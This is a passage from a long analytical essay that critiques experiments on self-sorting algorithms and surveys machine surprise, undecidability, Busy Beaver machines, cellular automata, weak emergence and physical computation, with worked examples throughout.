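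For numbers that swap only with their neighbours, the inversion count has a strong claim to be the right measure of error, because it equals the number of swaps still needed, though one could argue that neither measure is the correct one. The number of adjacent errors can be a very poor guide to how far a list is from sorted. The list 51, 52, … 100, 1, 2, … 50 has a single adjacent error, yet it needs 2,500 swaps, slightly more than an average random list. Measured by inversions, bubble sort and insertion sort only ever reduce error, so they belong with the magnets. The results with walls support this for bubble sort, since its numbers stay on their own side, like magnets separated by wood.

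Selection is a more interesting case because a number does get past an obstacle. The paper illustrates this detour with a short list in which a stuck number occupies the third place, so the 3 goes to the fourth instead. Orderliness drops until the 5 and the 6 have swapped. The list 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 3, with the 4 stuck, fits this description. When the 3 trades places with the 5, the list becomes 1, 2, 4, 3, 6, 5. Adjacent errors rise from one to two, but inversions fall from three to two. The detour therefore doesn't require the list to get further from order by the inversion count.

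By another measure, selection often goes backwards. Because its numbers can trade places over any distance, one might measure how far a list is from order by the fewest trades of any two numbers that would sort it. This is about 95 on average for a random list of 100, and every trade raises or lowers it by exactly one. Selection made 1,095.5 trades, so about 500 of them must have taken the list further from order by this measure. It would be odd to call these trades patience, since they happened with nothing stuck, as when the 2 in the earlier example took first place and then lost it.

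Whether these methods delay gratification therefore depends on the measure, and by the most natural one, bubble and insertion sort don't. The rise in the index with the number of stuck cells still needs an explanation, and the paper doesn't trace which moves produce it. The index is also hard to interpret. A run with no stuck cells always ends in perfect order, so its total gains must exceed its total losses, and the ratio between them must be above 1. An average of 0.24 therefore can't be a plain ratio of total gains to total losses.

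### How much clustering there was

The best-known result comes from lists in which different numbers follow different rules. The experimenters gave each number one of two algotypes at random, or one of three. All the mixtures sorted the list completely. Along the way, numbers with the same algotype tended to bunch together. As a control, the experimenters ran lists in which the two algotypes were in fact the same rule under different labels. The peak values were:

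| Mixture | Peak, different rules | Peak, control | Difference | When the peak came |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 42% of the run |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 21% of the run |
| Selection and insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 19% of the run |

The paper defines this measure in two ways. In the methods section, it is the fraction of numbers whose neighbours all share their algotype. With two algotypes assigned at random, both neighbours match in a quarter of cases, so the measure should start near 0.25. In a figure caption, it is the probability that a neighbour has the same algotype, which starts at 0.5. The reported curves start at 0.5, so the experimenters presumably used the second definition. But they report the same starting value for the mixture of all three algotypes, which should start at about one third. That mixture peaked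 at 0.62, which would be the strongest clustering relative to the starting value if it began at one third.

The control peaks are far above 0.5, even though the control's labels don't affect any move, because a peak is the highest value of something that fluctuates. In a list of 100 with random labels, the share of neighbouring pairs that match varies between snapshots with a standard deviation of about 0.05. The highest of ten unrelated snapshots will average around 0.58, and the highest of a hundred around 0.63. The control peaks lie in roughly this range. The rise from 0.5 to 0.72 therefore overstates the effect, and comparing the peaks with the control gives a better idea of its size. The differences from the control, 0.04 to 0.12, are modest, but with 100 runs behind each figure and a spread of about 0.05 between runs, they are too large to be due to chance.

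The caption also gives a peak of 60 per cent for the mixed lists and no significant deviation from 50 for the control. These figures fit the others if the caption describes curves averaged over all the runs, in which the fluctuations cancel out, while the text gives the average of each run's own peak. If the control used a single rule under two labels, it still isn't clear what a control for "bubble and selection" would be, or why it should differ from the one for "selection and insertion".

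### Why like ends up next to like

Four numbers can also show how clustering arises without any rule that mentions it. Start with 4, 3, 2, 1, where the 4 and the 2 follow the bubble rule and the 3 and the 1 follow selection. No two neighbours share a rule. Suppose the 1 acts first. Its target is the first place, so it trades with the 4:

| List | Rules | Matching neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | bubble, selection, bubble, selection | 0 of 3 |
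| 1, 3, 2, 4 | selection, selection, bubble, bubble | 2 of 3 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | selection, bubble, selection, bubble | 0 of 3 |

In the second move, the 2 swaps with a larger number on its left. This puts the list in order and breaks up the clusters that formed after the first move. The list is a convenient choice, and another might show no rise in clustering. The sorting rules explain the clustering here. A selection number can cross the list in one jump, while a bubble number has to move one step at a time, so the selection numbers gather near the left end for a while.

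An uneven spread of the two rules raises the measure even if the rules of neighbours are otherwise unrelated. Suppose that 70 per cent of the numbers in the left half of the list follow selection, and 30 per cent of those in the right half. Two neighbours in either half then share a rule with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58. In general, if a share p of the numbers in a region follow one rule and the rest follow the other, neighbours match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is one half when p is one half and higher otherwise. So if two rules spread their numbers unevenly by moving them at different speeds or in different directions, the measure will tend to go up.

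Zhang and colleagues suggested much the same thing. Their first hypothesis was that numbers with the more efficient rule reach their places early and form clusters, which the slower numbers break up when they arrive. To test this, they sorted lists in which each value from 1 to 10 occurred ten times. Sorting doesn't require equal numbers to trade places, so the order of algotypes within a group of equal numbers, such as the fives, can survive to the end of the sort.

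In the two mixtures that included selection, the clustering survived, with average final values of 0.65 (with bubble) and 0.70 (with insertion). In the mixture of bubble and insertion, which need about the same number of swaps, clustering peaked at 0.63 only 13 per cent of the way through the run and then declined. The experimenters accept that differences in efficiency can explain this pattern. The small excess in the bubble and insertion mixture doesn't refute the hypothesis, because two rules can need the same total number of swaps but spread them differently over the run. A bubble number can move at once, whereas an insertion number has to wait until everything to its left is in order.

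Levin tells Solms that when the repeated values remove the pressure to separate, the clustering "goes up". The paper's clustering peaks give little support for this. They were 0.69, 0.63 and 0.71 with repeated values and 0.72, 0.65 and 0.69 without them, so two of the three fell slightly. The paper also says that with repeats, both selection mixtures ended above their peaks without them, but the bubble and selection mixture ended at 0.65, below its peak of 0.72 without them. The figures do support the claim that clusters last longer with repeated values.

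The paper goes further and treats the steady final value as evidence that the clustering aims at a particular level, such as 0.69, rather than at maximum separation. But a process can stop at a certain level without aiming at it. If the two rules separated completely within every group of ten equal numbers, each group would have five of one followed by five of the other. With the same order in every group, only 80 of the 99 neighbouring pairs would match, or 0.81. Partial separation would give a value between 0.5 and 0.81. The paper defines a goal as a state that a system has some ability to reach "despite a range of challenges". Testing whether the clustering meets that definition would require disturbing the clusters during a run and checking whether the list returned to the same level, which the paper does not report doing.

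Solms offers another reading in the Thoughtforms Life Podcast conversation. He suggests that an agent can more easily predict a neighbour that follows the same rule, so an agent that wanted to reduce its uncertainty would prefer such neighbours. Levin says he had come to the same idea after a couple of months and calls it "a perfectly reasonable explanation", while granting that the algorithm contains nothing about making predictions. But if numbers gathered with their own kind for predictability, bubble and insertion should separate as well as any other pair. Instead, they show the smallest excess over the control, and their clusters fade even when repeated values would allow them to stay. Differences in movement explain this without requiring anything beyond the rules.

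In a further experiment, one algotype sorted upwards and the other downwards. No list became fully sorted. Orderliness started at about 50 per cent and settled at 42.5 per cent for downward bubble with upward selection, 73.7 for upward bubble with downward insertion, and 38.3 for downward selection with upward insertion. According to the discussion, individual numbers can go on moving after the overall pattern has settled. A two-number list shows how this can happen. If the 1 follows the upward bubble rule and the 2 follows the downward one, the 2 moves left when the order is 1, 2, and the 1 moves left when the order is 2, 1, so they trade places for ever. The proof that bubble sort must halt doesn't apply here, because half of these swaps create an inversion instead of removing one.

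### The order of turns

Levin calls the algorithms "fully deterministic" in his conversation with Solms, and the paper says they contain no randomness. This is true of each rule on its own, but the program runs each number as a separate thread alongside the others, and the paper doesn't specify how to choose which thread runs next. With ordinary threads, the operating system sets the order, which can differ between two runs that start from the same list.

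For bubble and insertion sort, the order of turns doesn't affect the number of swaps, but it can affect clustering. If the 4 acts first instead of the 1 in the example with 4, 3, 2, 1, it swaps with the 3 on its right, giving 3, 4, 2, 1. The 1 then swaps with the 3, the 2 with the 4, and the 4 with the 3. Sorting the list now takes four swaps instead of two. No more than one of the three neighbouring pairs matches at any point, so clustering peaks half as high as before, even though the rules and starting list are the same.

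So the published rules fully specify each step only if the state includes the order of turns. The system was therefore less transparent than Levin's reasons for choosing it require. The missing order doesn't make the clustering a product of chance, because the control also ran on threads and showed no clustering beyond the usual fluctuations. Rerunning the experiment with the order fixed or recorded would solve the transparency problem.

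### Whether it is still the same algorithm

Brett Hall objects that a crowd of self-moving numbers is not the algorithm programmers know. He makes the objection in *Ep 259* (March 2026), the last of three podcast episodes about Levin, which has "Bait and Switch" in its title. vladiim, who repeats the objection, adds that agents with different local strategies will "of course" separate, because that is what such models do.

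Zhang and colleagues made the change because they wanted a model that resembled the development of an embryo, where no central controller sees every cell and moves it into place, and cells often fail to do what they should. Letting each number run its own rule also allowed them to mix rules in one list, which they say is "impossible in the classic version".

That last remark concedes much of Hall's point. By Gurevich's standard, the self-sorting versions are different algorithms from the textbook ones, since their states and steps differ. A selection number, for instance, has a target position, which no element of a textbook list has. And if a textbook sort can't contain a mixture of rules, clustering can't be a fact about it that programmers overlooked for sixty years. The objection has less force against delayed gratification, where the problem is the measure used. The experimenters found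 backward steps by that measure in the textbook versions of all three methods, and for insertion the two versions didn't differ significantly.

But the "of course" is too quick. Knowing that local rules produce patterns isn't enough to predict that this pattern will appear, how strong it will be, or that it will remain after the sort in two of the three mixtures when values repeat. Predicting those things takes an argument about how the rules move numbers around, and as far as the paper shows, nobody had made one before the experiment. The modest version of Levin's lesson holds here, because the experiment revealed a pattern that people could then explain.

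Informal re-implementations have not yet tested the published figures. *Context Completes the Rule*, a notebook from March 2025, describes itself as replicating and extending the work. It uses 20 numbers and compares alternate pairs of neighbours in turn. It reports that lists still tend towards order when some swaps fail at random. Its mixed lists combine ordinary, backward, random and passive rules, but each rule is attached to a position in the list rather than to a number. A number therefore changes its rule whenever it moves, and the rules can't cluster. The notebook measures neither clustering nor delayed gratification. An interactive web page, *Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, lets visitors watch upward- and downward-sorting agents and stuck cells. A proper replication of the clustering would need rules that move with the numbers, a recorded order of turns, and average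 curves for each mixture and its control.

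## Behaviour that the rules fix but nobody can foresee

The clustering in the sorting runs surprised people who could see every rule. People have long asked whether a machine can surprise its programmers. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered a variant of her objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise, and replied that machines often surprised him.

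Turing says machines surprise him because he doesn't calculate enough to know what to expect, or calculates carelessly, assuming for instance that the voltage at one point will equal the voltage at another. By the time he has the result, he has forgotten the assumption. He expects a critic to say that the surprise comes from a creative act in his own mind and is no credit to the machine. He answers that the same is true of a surprise that comes from a person or a book.

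Turing thinks people believe machines can't surprise us because they assume that a mind which takes in a fact takes in all its consequences at once, a mistake he considers especially common among philosophers and mathematicians. If they were right, a student who had read the axioms of geometry would already know every theorem and would gain nothing by working through the proofs. The fourth premise of the hidden-surprise argument depends on the same assumption, that people who know a complete model also know what follows from it. But a model can be complete in the sense that its rules fix everything the system will do, without enabling anyone to foresee it.

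Turing also describes a case where the observer lacks the rules. He had set up a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-digit number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the answers to predict the next one. Anyone with the program could have worked out every answer with pencil and paper. Levin's advice to find out what a system can do by experiment would have worked badly here, because no practical number of trials would have revealed the program's rules.

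### A program that looks wrong

In *Is this the simplest (and most surprising) sorting algorithm ever?*, Fung (2021) presents a program that seems to contain an obvious mistake. With A[i] for the number in place i of a list of n numbers, it reads:

```
for i = 1 to n
  for j = 1 to n
    if A[i] < A[j], swap A[i] and A[j]
```

A programmer would expect the inner loop to start just after place i, and the comparison to point the other way. As it stands, whenever j lies to the right of i, the program brings the larger number forward, which is the wrong direction for ascending order. It even compares each number with itself. Yet it sorts every list. On 3, 1, 2 it does this:

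| Pass | Swap | List afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| start | – | 3, 1, 2 |
| i = 1 | none | 3, 1, 2 |
| i = 2 | the 1 with the 3 in first place | 1, 3, 2 |
| i = 3 | the 2 with the 3 in second place | 1, 2, 3 |

No list of three numbers needs fewer swaps than the one in the table. If the list starts as 1, 2, 3, the first pass swaps the 1 with the 2 and then the 2 with the 3. That gives 3, 1, 2, and the later passes put the list back in order with the two swaps in the table.

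A short proof by induction explains why the program works. The first pass puts the largest number in first place, because the program swaps in every larger number it meets. Now suppose that after pass i the first i numbers are in ascending order and the last of them is the largest in the whole list. In the next pass, the program compares the number in place i + 1, call it x, with the numbers before it. It swaps x with the first number larger than x. The displaced number, now in place i + 1, then swaps with the next larger one, and so on, until each larger number has moved up one place and the largest is in place i + 1. The rest of the pass changes nothing, since no number further right is larger. The first i + 1 numbers are now in order with the largest at the end, so after n passes the whole list is sorted.

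From its second pass onwards, the program therefore works as insertion sort. The proof also gives the number of swaps. If the numbers are all different, each x swaps once for every larger number before it, so the later passes together make as many swaps as there are inversions after the first pass. On a list of 100 numbers that is already in order, the program makes 99 swaps in the first pass and 99 more to restore the order.

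Most of the surprise here comes from knowing what sorting programs usually look like. A reader who had never seen one would have no reason to expect the comparison to point the other way. The surprise goes away once the reader sees that after pass i, the first i numbers are in order. This follows from the program, although the program doesn't state it.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

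Somebody had to think of the statement, though. Turing's 1936 work implies that no single method can find such statements for every program, or even determine for every program whether it ever halts.

Suppose a program H takes the text of any program P and any input, always stops, and correctly reports whether P would halt on that input. We could then build a second program, D, which takes the text of a program P and uses H to check whether P would halt when given P's own text as input. D loops forever if H reports yes and halts if H reports no. When D is given its own text, it therefore loops if H reports that it halts, and halts if H reports that it loops. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

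D is rather easy to understand. Anyone who knows what H reports about D can predict that D will do the opposite. For any one program and input, some method gives the right answer, because if one program always prints "yes" and another always prints "no", one of the two must be right. The difficulty is knowing which one to trust. The theorem rules out only a single method that is right for all programs.

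In 1953 the logician Henry Gordon Rice published a far more general result. It concerns properties that depend only on the function a program computes. Two programs compute the same function if they halt on the same inputs and give the same outputs when they halt, so they either both have such a property or both lack it. If at least one program has the property and at least one lacks it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

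Sorting is a simple example of how the proof works. Given any program P and input x, we can write a program Q that accepts a list, runs P on x, discards the result and then sorts the list. Q sorts every list if P halts on x, and otherwise never reaches the sorting step. A method that could distinguish sorting programs from all others would therefore solve the halting problem.

Yet people have proved that bubble sort sorts every list, and Fung has proved the same of his program. Rice's theorem allows proofs about particular programs, methods that handle a large class of programs, and methods that sometimes answer "don't know". It also doesn't cover questions about how a program gets to its output. For example, one can decide whether a program takes more than a thousand steps on a given input by running it for a thousand steps and checking whether it has halted.

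This limits how far the two theorems support Levin's argument. The mixed lists in the sorting experiment all ended in ascending order, so whether like numbers bunched together along the way isn't a property of the function computed, and Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it. Running the program on a given list with a given order of turns shows whether they bunch. The surprises in that experiment are much closer to Fung's than to undecidable behaviour.

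The theory of algorithms itself gives us reason to expect surprises, which is a more general difficulty for the view that surprise shows the theory to be incomplete. The halting theorem, which is part of that theory, implies that no fixed procedure can foresee what every program does.

### What a five-state machine can do

Even a short program can be hard to analyse. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó invented the Busy Beaver game, which concerns Turing machines that use two symbols, 0 and 1, and start on a tape full of 0s. S(n) is the largest number of steps that any such machine with n states (settings of its control unit) takes before halting. No program can compute S(n) for every n. If one could, we could solve the halting problem by running any of these n-state machines for S(n) steps and, if it was still going, concluding that it would never halt.

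*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that S(5) is 47,176,870. The machine that takes this many steps has the following table, where each entry gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state.

| State | Reading 0 | Reading 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, right, B | 1, left, C |
| B | 1, right, C | 1, right, B |
| C | 1, right, D | 0, left, E |
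| D | 1, left, A | 1, left, D |
| E | halt | 0, left, A |

After six steps the machine is in state E, the only state in which it can halt, but it carries on because the head is over a 1. A person working through one step every second, day and night, would need about a year and a half to reach the point where it reads a 0 in that state and halts. The table completely determines the number of steps, but nothing in it suggests that the number is so large.

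Experts were poor at predicting what would be proved. Radó wrote in 1963 that the case of four states looked "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady published a proof in 1983 that S(4) is 107, and in 1990 he predicted that nobody would ever prove the value for five. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found the winning five-state machine in 1989, but proving that it was the winner required showing that every other five-state machine either never halts or halts after no more steps.

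There are more than 16 trillion tables with five states. The proof cuts this to 181,385,789 by leaving out machines that differ from others only in the names of their states or in entries they never use. It runs the machines that halt until they stop. Running a machine can't show that it will never halt, so for most of the rest the proof uses programs that the collaborators call deciders. Many of these look for a set of configurations (full states, in Gurevich's sense) that includes the starting one, contains no halting ones, and can't be left once the machine is in it. The simplest case is a machine that, when it reads 0 in state A, writes 0, moves right and stays in A. It can only reach configurations with a blank tape and state A, so one can see without running it that it never halts. Fung's proof works in a similar way, by finding something that is true after one pass and showing that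 the next pass keeps it true.

No decider works for all machines, and 13 of the five-state machines needed individual proofs. One of these, Skelet #1, falls into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. At a billion steps a second, it would take over 10³⁵ years to get there, and until then it would look chaotic. Blanchard and colleagues nevertheless proved that it never halts. Many of them were amateurs who worked together online, and they wrote the whole proof in Coq, a program that checks each logical step.

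Nobody knows the maximum number of steps a six-state machine can take before halting. The current record holder takes more than 2↑↑↑5 steps, a tower of powers of 2 whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos. Whether another six-state machine, Antihydra, ever halts depends on a simple sequence. It starts at 8, and each later number is 3/2 times the one before, rounded down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on. Antihydra halts if the sequence so far ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If each number were odd or even at random, the probability of this would be about 10 to the power of minus 224 million. But nobody has proved whether Antihydra halts, and the problem resembles others that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades.

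A harder case for completeness about consequences is a machine with 748 states that searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, and halts only if it finds one. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs for ever, but by a theorem of Kurt Gödel no proof from those axioms can establish this. The machine's table still specifies every step, and adding an axiom to ZF would change what mathematicians can prove about the machine without changing what it does. The gap is therefore in the axioms, although someone who takes "follows from the rules" to mean "has a proof in ZF" would have to call the table incomplete about consequences.

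### Irreducible steps and coarser questions

If a machine does halt, we can find that out by running it and waiting. The physicist Stephen Wolfram has argued that for many systems there is no faster way to learn what they will do. He calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can find its state after, say, a million steps more quickly than working through all million.

Wolfram's favourite examples are elementary cellular automata. Such an automaton is a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1. At each step, every cell's new value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Some produce patterns that look random. Based on numerical experiments, Wolfram conjectured that most of the complex automata are irreducible.

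Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, point out that physicists seldom want every detail. They looked for ways to group neighbouring cells into blocks, give each block a single value, and find a new rule that predicts the blocks directly. The new rule qualifies only if running the original rule and then grouping gives the same result as grouping first and then running the new rule, for every possible starting row.

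Rule 146 passes this test in an instructive way. Under this rule a cell becomes 1 if it and both neighbours are 1, or if it is 0 and exactly one neighbour is 1. The results generally look random. Now group the cells in threes and give a block the value 1 only if all its cells are 1:

| Step of rule 146 | Cells | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 111 111 111 000 | 0 1 1 1 0 |
| 1 | 001 011 111 110 100 | |
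| 2 | 010 001 111 100 010 | |
| 3 | 101 010 111 010 101 | 0 0 1 0 0 |

Every three steps of rule 146, the blocks take one step of rule 128, under which a cell is 1 only if it and both neighbours were 1. This is because, under rule 146, three cells in a row can all be 1 only if those three and the cells on either side were all 1 one step earlier. So runs of three or more 1s lose a cell at each end with every step, and no new ones form. A run of 1,001 shrinks to a single cell after 500 steps, however chaotic its surroundings.

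The two physicists found groupings for 240 of the 256 rules. The other 16 may have none, or may need larger blocks than their computers could search. Finding a grouping doesn't guarantee that the behaviour can be predicted, because some of the new rules are as complicated as the old ones.

It's less clear how far the result helps with systems that really are irreducible, since nobody has proved that rule 146 is. The only elementary rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be proven irreducible was rule 110, which can imitate any computer. They report only one easily predictable grouping for it, in which a block has the value 1 only when it holds the pattern 01010. Rule 110 never produces that pattern, so every block is 0 after the starting row, a prediction they admit is trivial. They also describe an automaton in which each cell holds a letter governed by rule 110 and a digit governed by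 rule 128. Ignoring the letters leaves a system that is simple to predict, but only because the letters and digits never affect each other. So their work shows that a system with irreducible detail can still be predictable at a coarser scale, but not that interesting irreducible systems usually are.

The reader of Fung's program lacked a proof that fits in a paragraph, whereas an irreducible process has no such shortcut, so a cleverer reader would be no better off. The only way to find the millionth state is to apply the rules a million times, but this works because the rules leave nothing out.

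### Weak emergence

Philosophers call behaviour of this kind weakly emergent. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, defines the term for a system of small parts that change according to a rule. A large-scale feature of the system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from that rule and the outside conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule repeatedly. If the system is closed and deterministic, the only outside condition is its starting state.

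His main example is John Conway's Game of Life, played on a grid of cells that are alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. Some patterns are easy to predict. A group of five cells called a glider moves one square diagonally every four steps, so after four million steps in an empty grid it will have moved a million squares. Another group of five, the R pentomino, throws out debris in all directions. The only known way to find out whether it will grow for ever is to run it, and it turns out to stop growing after 1,103 steps.

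Bedau insists that weak emergence depends on whether a derivation shorter than simulation exists, not on whether anyone has found one. Even a being with unlimited powers of calculation would have to run the simulation, though she would finish it faster than we do. But the definition also requires that the feature be derivable from the rule and the starting state. So if a pattern in a sorting run is weakly emergent, the formal model is complete about that pattern in the sense of consequences. Weak emergence therefore gives little support to Levin's strong conclusion.

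Weak emergence is also hard to prove. Bedau writes only that "as far as anyone knows" the R pentomino's fate can't be found without simulation. If somebody found a shortcut, its fate would never have been weakly emergent. Someone who had counted bubble sort's swaps for years without thinking of inversions might have wrongly concluded that the count could only be found by running the sort. The evidence that a pattern can only come from simulation is often that nobody has found a proof yet, which is evidence about what people know.

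Some philosophers conclude that weak emergence is about knowledge. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports such an objection by Wilson, who thinks a definition based on what one can't derive can only describe the state of our knowledge. The paper then offers a reading of weak emergence that isn't tied to knowledge. Bedau (2008), in *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, replies that the complexity lies in the network of small causes, which exists whether or not anybody tries to explain it. He seems right about the cases where no shortcut exists, but it is difficult to know which cases those are.

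*Varieties of Emergence* instead calls a phenomenon weakly emergent when truths about it are unexpected given the low-level principles. By that definition, the swap count is weakly emergent for anyone who didn't expect it. Bedau's definition excludes it for everyone, because the inversion theorem gives the count without a simulation.

### Surprise as a test

Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, accept that surprise depends on the observer and build a test on it. They thought that researchers who simulate living things used the word "emergence" too freely, a complaint Levin shares. Their test has three conditions:

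1. Design: someone has built the system by describing local interactions in one language.
2. Observation: an observer who knows the design fully describes the system's overall behaviour in another language.
3. Surprise: the link between the two isn't obvious to that observer.

One of their examples is an ant on a grid of black and white squares, invented by Christopher Langton. When the ant steps on a black square, it paints the square white and turns left. When it steps on a white square, it paints the square black and turns right. After thousands of moves, it starts to build a "highway", a repeating strip that extends in one direction for ever. The ant passes their test because the rules describe only single squares and turns, the highway is a pattern across thousands of squares, and people who know the rules don't expect it.

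Simulated flocks of birds also passed the test when they first appeared in 1987. Each bird keeps its distance from its neighbours, matches their heading and moves towards their average position, and the flock parts round obstacles and closes up again. The technique has since become so common in computer graphics that Ronald and colleagues think it may no longer pass. The three rules are the same as in 1987, and only the observers have changed, as the student did by learning the proof about inversions.

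Ronald and colleagues also discuss a robot that follows walls although it has only two routines, one for avoiding obstacles and one for seeking walls. Its designer, Luc Steels, called the behaviour emergent because neither routine uses the idea of keeping an equal distance from the wall. His reason is very nearly the second premise of the hidden-surprise argument, that no step of the code mentions the behaviour. Ronald and colleagues disagree with him because anyone who knows the two routines can easily work out that the robot will follow walls, even though the behaviour is absent from the code.

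Sometimes the surprise doesn't fade. Ronald and Sipper, in *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life*, imagine an engineer who builds a face scanner for a city hall with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights set in training. The scanner recognises 98.5 per cent of faces in the laboratory but only 2.3 per cent on its first day at the entrance. The engineer discovers that the lighting is different but can't explain the failure in terms of the weights, and can only retrain the network on the spot. Ronald and Sipper recommend especially strict testing for such products, which is close to Levin's modest lesson.

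Even this engineer has a model that specifies every step. Given the same pictures from the entrance, the same weights will produce the same wrong answers every time, and anyone could check the arithmetic. The engineer lacks a description, less detailed than the weights but more detailed than the recognition rate, that would connect the change of light to the mistakes. A faster computer would not supply one, because it would only produce the same mistakes sooner. If the scanner's formal model is incomplete in any way besides not letting the engineer foresee the mistakes, it is incomplete because it does not explain them.

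## What physical machines do that their programs' models leave out

The face scanner's weights give the same wrong answers on any device that does the arithmetic correctly. A real processor also takes time, heats up, disturbs its own memory and occasionally makes arithmetic errors. Programs don't specify these effects, which usually don't matter. But engineers have found cases where they change a result or leak secret data, and those cases test whether a formal model can fully describe the physical system.

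To compare a device with a model, one first has to specify which physical conditions of the device count as which states of the model. Philosophers call this assignment a mapping. It is correct if, whenever the model goes from state P to state Q, any physical condition that counts as P leads to one that counts as Q.

### Which voltages count as 1

If people may choose any mapping they like, the comparison becomes worthless. In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir (2022) retells the philosopher Hilary Putnam's 1988 argument for this. The argument compares a machine that only alternates between two states, P and Q, with a rock observed for six minutes. Putnam assumes that the rock is never in exactly the same physical condition twice. Its conditions at one-minute intervals, from the start to the sixth minute, are labelled p0 to p6. If P stands for "p0, p2, p4 or p6" and Q for "p1,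 p3 or p5", the rock goes through P, Q, P, Q, P, Q, P, just as the machine does. The same method works for any other sequence of states. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor.

If Putnam and Searle were right, a rock would run bubble sort as truly as a laptop does. The usual reply is to restrict which mappings count. Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock did in those six minutes, not what it would have done from a different start, whereas a laptop that sorts 3, 1, 2 would also have sorted 2, 3, 1. Shagrir thinks the philosopher David Chalmers's account of implementation, developed in answer to Putnam and Searle, largely avoids the problem.

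A smaller uncertainty remains even with these restrictions, as Shagrir shows with a simple device that takes two input voltages and produces one output voltage. The output is high (7–10 volts) if both inputs are high, low (0–3 volts) if both are low, and medium (4–6 volts) otherwise.

| Inputs | Output | If only high counts as 1 | If medium and high count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
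| high, medium | medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, low | medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| medium, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| medium, low | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

In the third column the device is an AND gate, whose output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. In the fourth it is an OR gate, whose output is 1 when at least one input is 1. Both mappings treat inputs and outputs alike and hold for every possible input, so they avoid the flaw in Putnam's.

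The effect carries over to larger circuits. Shagrir describes a second device, whose output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If only high counts as 1, this is an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. An AND gate and an XOR gate together can add two binary digits. For 1 + 1, the AND gate gives 1 and the XOR gate gives 0, which makes 10, or two in binary. If medium also counts as 1, both devices are OR gates and the same voltages give 11, so the pair no longer adds correctly.

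Shagrir argues that the device's physical properties can't settle which gate it is, because they support both answers equally. He thinks the answer depends on what the voltages represent. If medium and low both stand for zero, the first device is an AND gate. Critics such as the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini deny that meaning helps determine what a system computes. One familiar objection is that a calculator would still do the same computation if its 0s and 1s stood for apples and oranges. Shagrir accepts this, because such a change leaves the voltages in the same groups, but he holds that regrouping them changes the computation.

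However that dispute is resolved, the gate's rules don't fully describe the device. One can't work out which gate the device is from a full record of its voltages, or predict the voltages from the rules for an AND gate. When the AND gate's output is 0, the actual voltage may be medium or low, and a lamp that lights up at 4 volts would respond to this difference even though the rules leave it out.

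### Two results from one grain

Bongard and Levin (2022), in *There's Plenty of Room Right Here*, call it "polycomputing" when a material gives the results of more than one computation in the same place at the same time. They add that the material must have been designed or evolved to produce those results, and that another part of it or another device must be able to read them. They think living things do this constantly. One of their examples is a spider's web, which catches prey and also senses sound.

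They also argue that whether something is a computer depends on the observer. On their account, a thing is a computer to the extent that treating it as one helps somebody predict and control it better than other descriptions do. Putnam's rock does not qualify, because one can write down his mapping only after recording what the rock did, so the mapping predicts nothing.

Their main engineering example is a sheet of 30 grains that acts as an AND gate at one frequency of vibration and as an XOR gate at a higher one. In *Universal Mechanical Polycomputation in Granular Matter*, Parsa, Witthaus and colleagues later looked for a material that acts as two NAND gates. A NAND gate outputs 0 only if both inputs are 1, and NAND gates alone are enough to build every other logical operation. The round grains were packed in a five-by-six lattice, and each could have any stiffness between 1 and 10. Two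 grains served as inputs, a third served as the output, and a fourth shook constantly to supply power. Strong shaking counted as 1, and little or none counted as 0. An evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the better candidates in each generation and varies them at random, chose the stiffnesses and the positions of the inputs.

Interference between waves can produce a NAND gate. If three waves have equal strength and each is a third of a cycle behind the one before, any two add up to a wave of the same strength, but all three together cancel out. When the power source sends the first wave to the output grain and the two inputs send the others, the grain shakes at full strength with no input or one, and stays still with both. Evolved materials are messier, but they also combine waves that have travelled through many grains. Because small vibrations at different frequencies barely affect each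 other, one grain can combine waves in this way at two frequencies at once.

Parsa and colleagues found a material in which the output grain acted as a NAND gate at both 10 and 20 hertz, though only moderately well. Another grain, which nobody had chosen as an output, did at least as well at both frequencies. An earlier material, which they had evolved for 10 hertz alone, also showed traces of NAND behaviour at 7, 18 and 35 hertz.

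Someone who knew only the rules for the 10-hertz gate would therefore miss much of what the material does. But all of these results come from a computer simulation, which calculates the forces between grains from fixed formulas. The second gate and the unplanned traces at other frequencies follow from that formal model, even though the gate's rules leave them out. The second gate also exists whether or not an observer looks for it.

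### A circuit that needed unconnected cells

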